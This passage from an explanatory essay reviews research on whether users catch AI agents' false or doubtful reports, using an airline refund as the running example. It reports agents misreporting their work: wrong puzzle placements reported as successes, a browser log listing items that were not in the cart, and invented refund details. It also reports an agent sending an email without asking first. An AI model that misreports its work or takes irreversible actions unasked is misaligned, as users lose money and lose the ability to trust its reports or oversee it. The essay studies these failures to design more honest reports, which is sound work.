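One participant said they did not check because the tool had already summarized the key information. A tidy breakdown of doubts can evidently feel like a check that someone else has done. Airline customers might also skip checking if they were shown separate percentages for the fare rules, the refund request and the bank transfer. But the diagram differed from the other formats in more than its level of detail, so its layout could be responsible. The paper's figures on confidence in the model also conflict, with the diagram group lowest in one analysis and highest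 in another.

General warnings can change attitudes without helping people decide. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards describing the risks of language models. Some cards were specific to health, and some sets also explained why errors arise. All participants then viewed the same five health conversations.

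The cards lowered trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (*d* = −0.45, meaning 0.45 standard deviations). Health-specific cards lowered it further than general ones (*d* = −0.26), while the effect of explaining the causes was not statistically significant. Participants' confidence in deciding when to use a language model was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether anyone made better decisions, and confidence is a poor measure of that, because in the disclaimer-only group, people who understood language models less were more confident about when to rely on them.

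Data from real conversations suggest that hedges have at most a small effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 chatbot responses and the user's next message after each. When a response contained uncertain wording, users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation than to carry on (a ratio of 1.10). In technical help, uncertain wording was associated with more such requests and fewer outright objections. The data can't show that the wording caused the difference. They also don't record visits to other websites, so the only checking they capture is asking the same chatbot again, which would be little use to a customer whose agent has misread its own records.

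### When the user cannot see the action

The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues most closely reproduces the airline customer's position. An AI worker based on GPT-4.1 places puzzle pieces on a board according to a human partner's instructions, then reports what it has done. The partner knows the target pattern but can't see the board. "The pink piece" may describe several of the 24 pieces, so the worker can place the wrong one and report success by mistake.

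The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the UK. Each participant saw one version of the messages and decided whether to accept each placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The worker had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
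| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants could not tell correct placements from wrong ones. The precise description expressed no doubt, but it reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points and hardly reduced acceptance of correct ones. Participants knew which piece they wanted, so they could notice when the description didn't match it.

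Adding well-placed hedges lowered acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People then did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to put these hedges, which a real agent can't do.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much less useful. Of the placements they flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements, so they were little better than the random flags in the worked example. Acceptance of correct placements dropped from 87% to 49% when they carried such a hedge. Acceptance of wrong placements without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance, though the rise could be chance. Agents' estimates of their own success are often no better than this, so an airline should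 test whether its agent's uncertainty estimates predict failures before showing them to customers.

Participants judged recordings and had nothing to lose. The puzzle worker also failed far more often than a usable refund agent would, and people might respond differently to an occasional expression of uncertainty from a reliable agent.

### People supervising agents that act

Studies of people doing live work with agents show how often users' checks fail. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that passing these tests didn't guarantee correct code.

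Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more checking than running the supplied tests, but the extra checks were often generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

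The decision rule assumes that a check works. If the user's checks caught only 28 in 71 failures, or 39%, checking the 20 doubtful tasks in the worked example would still leave about 3.6 of their six failures undetected. The total cost would be about $382 instead of $200, hardly better than checking nothing. A missing refund is easier to find than a subtle code defect because a single lookup in the right database can confirm it. A report that directs the user to that lookup may therefore be more useful than one that only raises doubt.

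A clearer record of the agent's steps doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one run, when a participant was ordering pizza and side dishes, the log recorded three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

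The researchers then designed an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each study had 12 participants, so these estimates are rough.

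Trust in an agent also depends on whether the user had a chance to stop it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an agent for several tasks. They trusted it less after it sent an email without showing them a preview than after a higher-stakes task in which it identified a file they could check themselves. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without asking. The tasks differed in other ways, but the result suggests that an honest report afterwards may not make up for not asking the user to confirm an irreversible action.

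Experienced users already treat agents' reports with some caution. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 frequent users about failures in delegated work. When agents misrepresented what they had done, participants commonly responded by checking the work manually. One participant now always reads the code changes before committing them instead of relying on the agent's summary. Participants also tended to expect the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice.

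None of these studies tested how users with something at stake decide whether to check an agent's work after it acts and admits doubt about the result. Mittal and colleagues found 23 papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar contributions on AI systems that express too much certainty, none of which studied agents doing delegated work.

An airline could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning customers, over several months, to receive either a plain "refund processed" message or one that gives the evidence and the remaining doubt. It would count how many missing refunds customers caught in time and how many they queried that had gone through, and check whether they responded less to warnings as the months went by.

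### Does admitting uncertainty backfire?

An agent that admits doubt may lose some of its customers' trust, but its correct work can remain almost as usable. The health-risk cards lowered trust, and hedged puzzle messages sounded much less confident than unhedged ones (58 against 86 on a 100-point scale). With well-placed hedges, people still accepted 74% of the worker's correct placements, compared with 79% without hedges, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company might also object that customers who see frequent warnings will learn to ignore them.

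False certainty also tends to annoy users when they discover that an agent's claim was false, though the annoyance may not last. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than did people who had only read about it, and they were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned to cope with such failures, or people who mind them less may use agents more.

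The claim about ignored warnings is plausible but largely untested for agents. In the worked example, 14 of the 20 flagged tasks are fine, so a user has about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong in the first three checks. A user who then ignores the warnings would again lose $400. Dissanayake and colleagues found limited evidence that vigilance can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the study didn't involve repeated warnings.

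The usual reply to the objection is that specific, checkable statements help where general hedges don't. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under every message, so it doesn't help the customer work out which refund to check. The puzzle experiment is good evidence for this reply, because a precise description improved decisions without any hedge.

Detail in a report is useful only if it is true and gives the reader something to compare with the world, such as a refund's reference number or the date by which the money should arrive. The diagram of arguments was specific, yet people checked less when they had it. The puzzle descriptions were true because the researchers wrote them from the pieces that the worker had actually placed. An agent that never issued a refund can still invent an amount, a card and a reference number, and the extra detail would make the false claim more convincing.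 Biswas and Lin found a milder version of this problem in chatbot responses, where wording that appealed to research, reports or experts was about 24 times as common as a web address the reader could open.

### A model report for the refund

A good report on the $686 refund covers what the agent did, what it confirmed and how, what remains unknown, and what the customer should do. If the payment service has accepted the request, the report could read as follows.

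> On Monday 2 March I asked the payment service to refund $686 to your card ending in 4417. I then looked up the refund (reference RF-20931), which the service has accepted and lists as "pending". It should take five to ten business days, but I can't see your bank account, so I can't confirm when the money will arrive. You can check your card statement on 16 March. It may show a refund, or the original payment may have disappeared. If you see neither, you can reply with the reference number and a member of staff will trace it. I'd ask you not to dispute the charge with your bank before 16 March, because you could be credited twice.

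The message expresses doubt only about the bank account, and it includes a date and a way to settle the question. It contains no general disclaimer or percentage. Other situations call for different contents.

| What the agent finds | What it can confirm | What remains unknown | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never sent a request, and a lookup shows no refund | The refund has not been issued | Whether staff will approve one | Wait for a named member of staff to reply by a stated date |
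| The request timed out, and a lookup shows no refund yet | It sent one request | Whether that request will still go through | Wait for the result of the next lookup, at a stated time, before asking for another refund |
| The refund record reads "failed" | The card has not received the money | Whether another payment method will work | Supply other payment details through the airline's website |

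The airline in Advani's example should have sent the message in the first row. To make sure it does so in future, a program should copy the amount, status and reference number from the payment record into the message, and the model should write only the surrounding sentences. If the program finds no record, it can block any message that tells the customer a refund has been processed.
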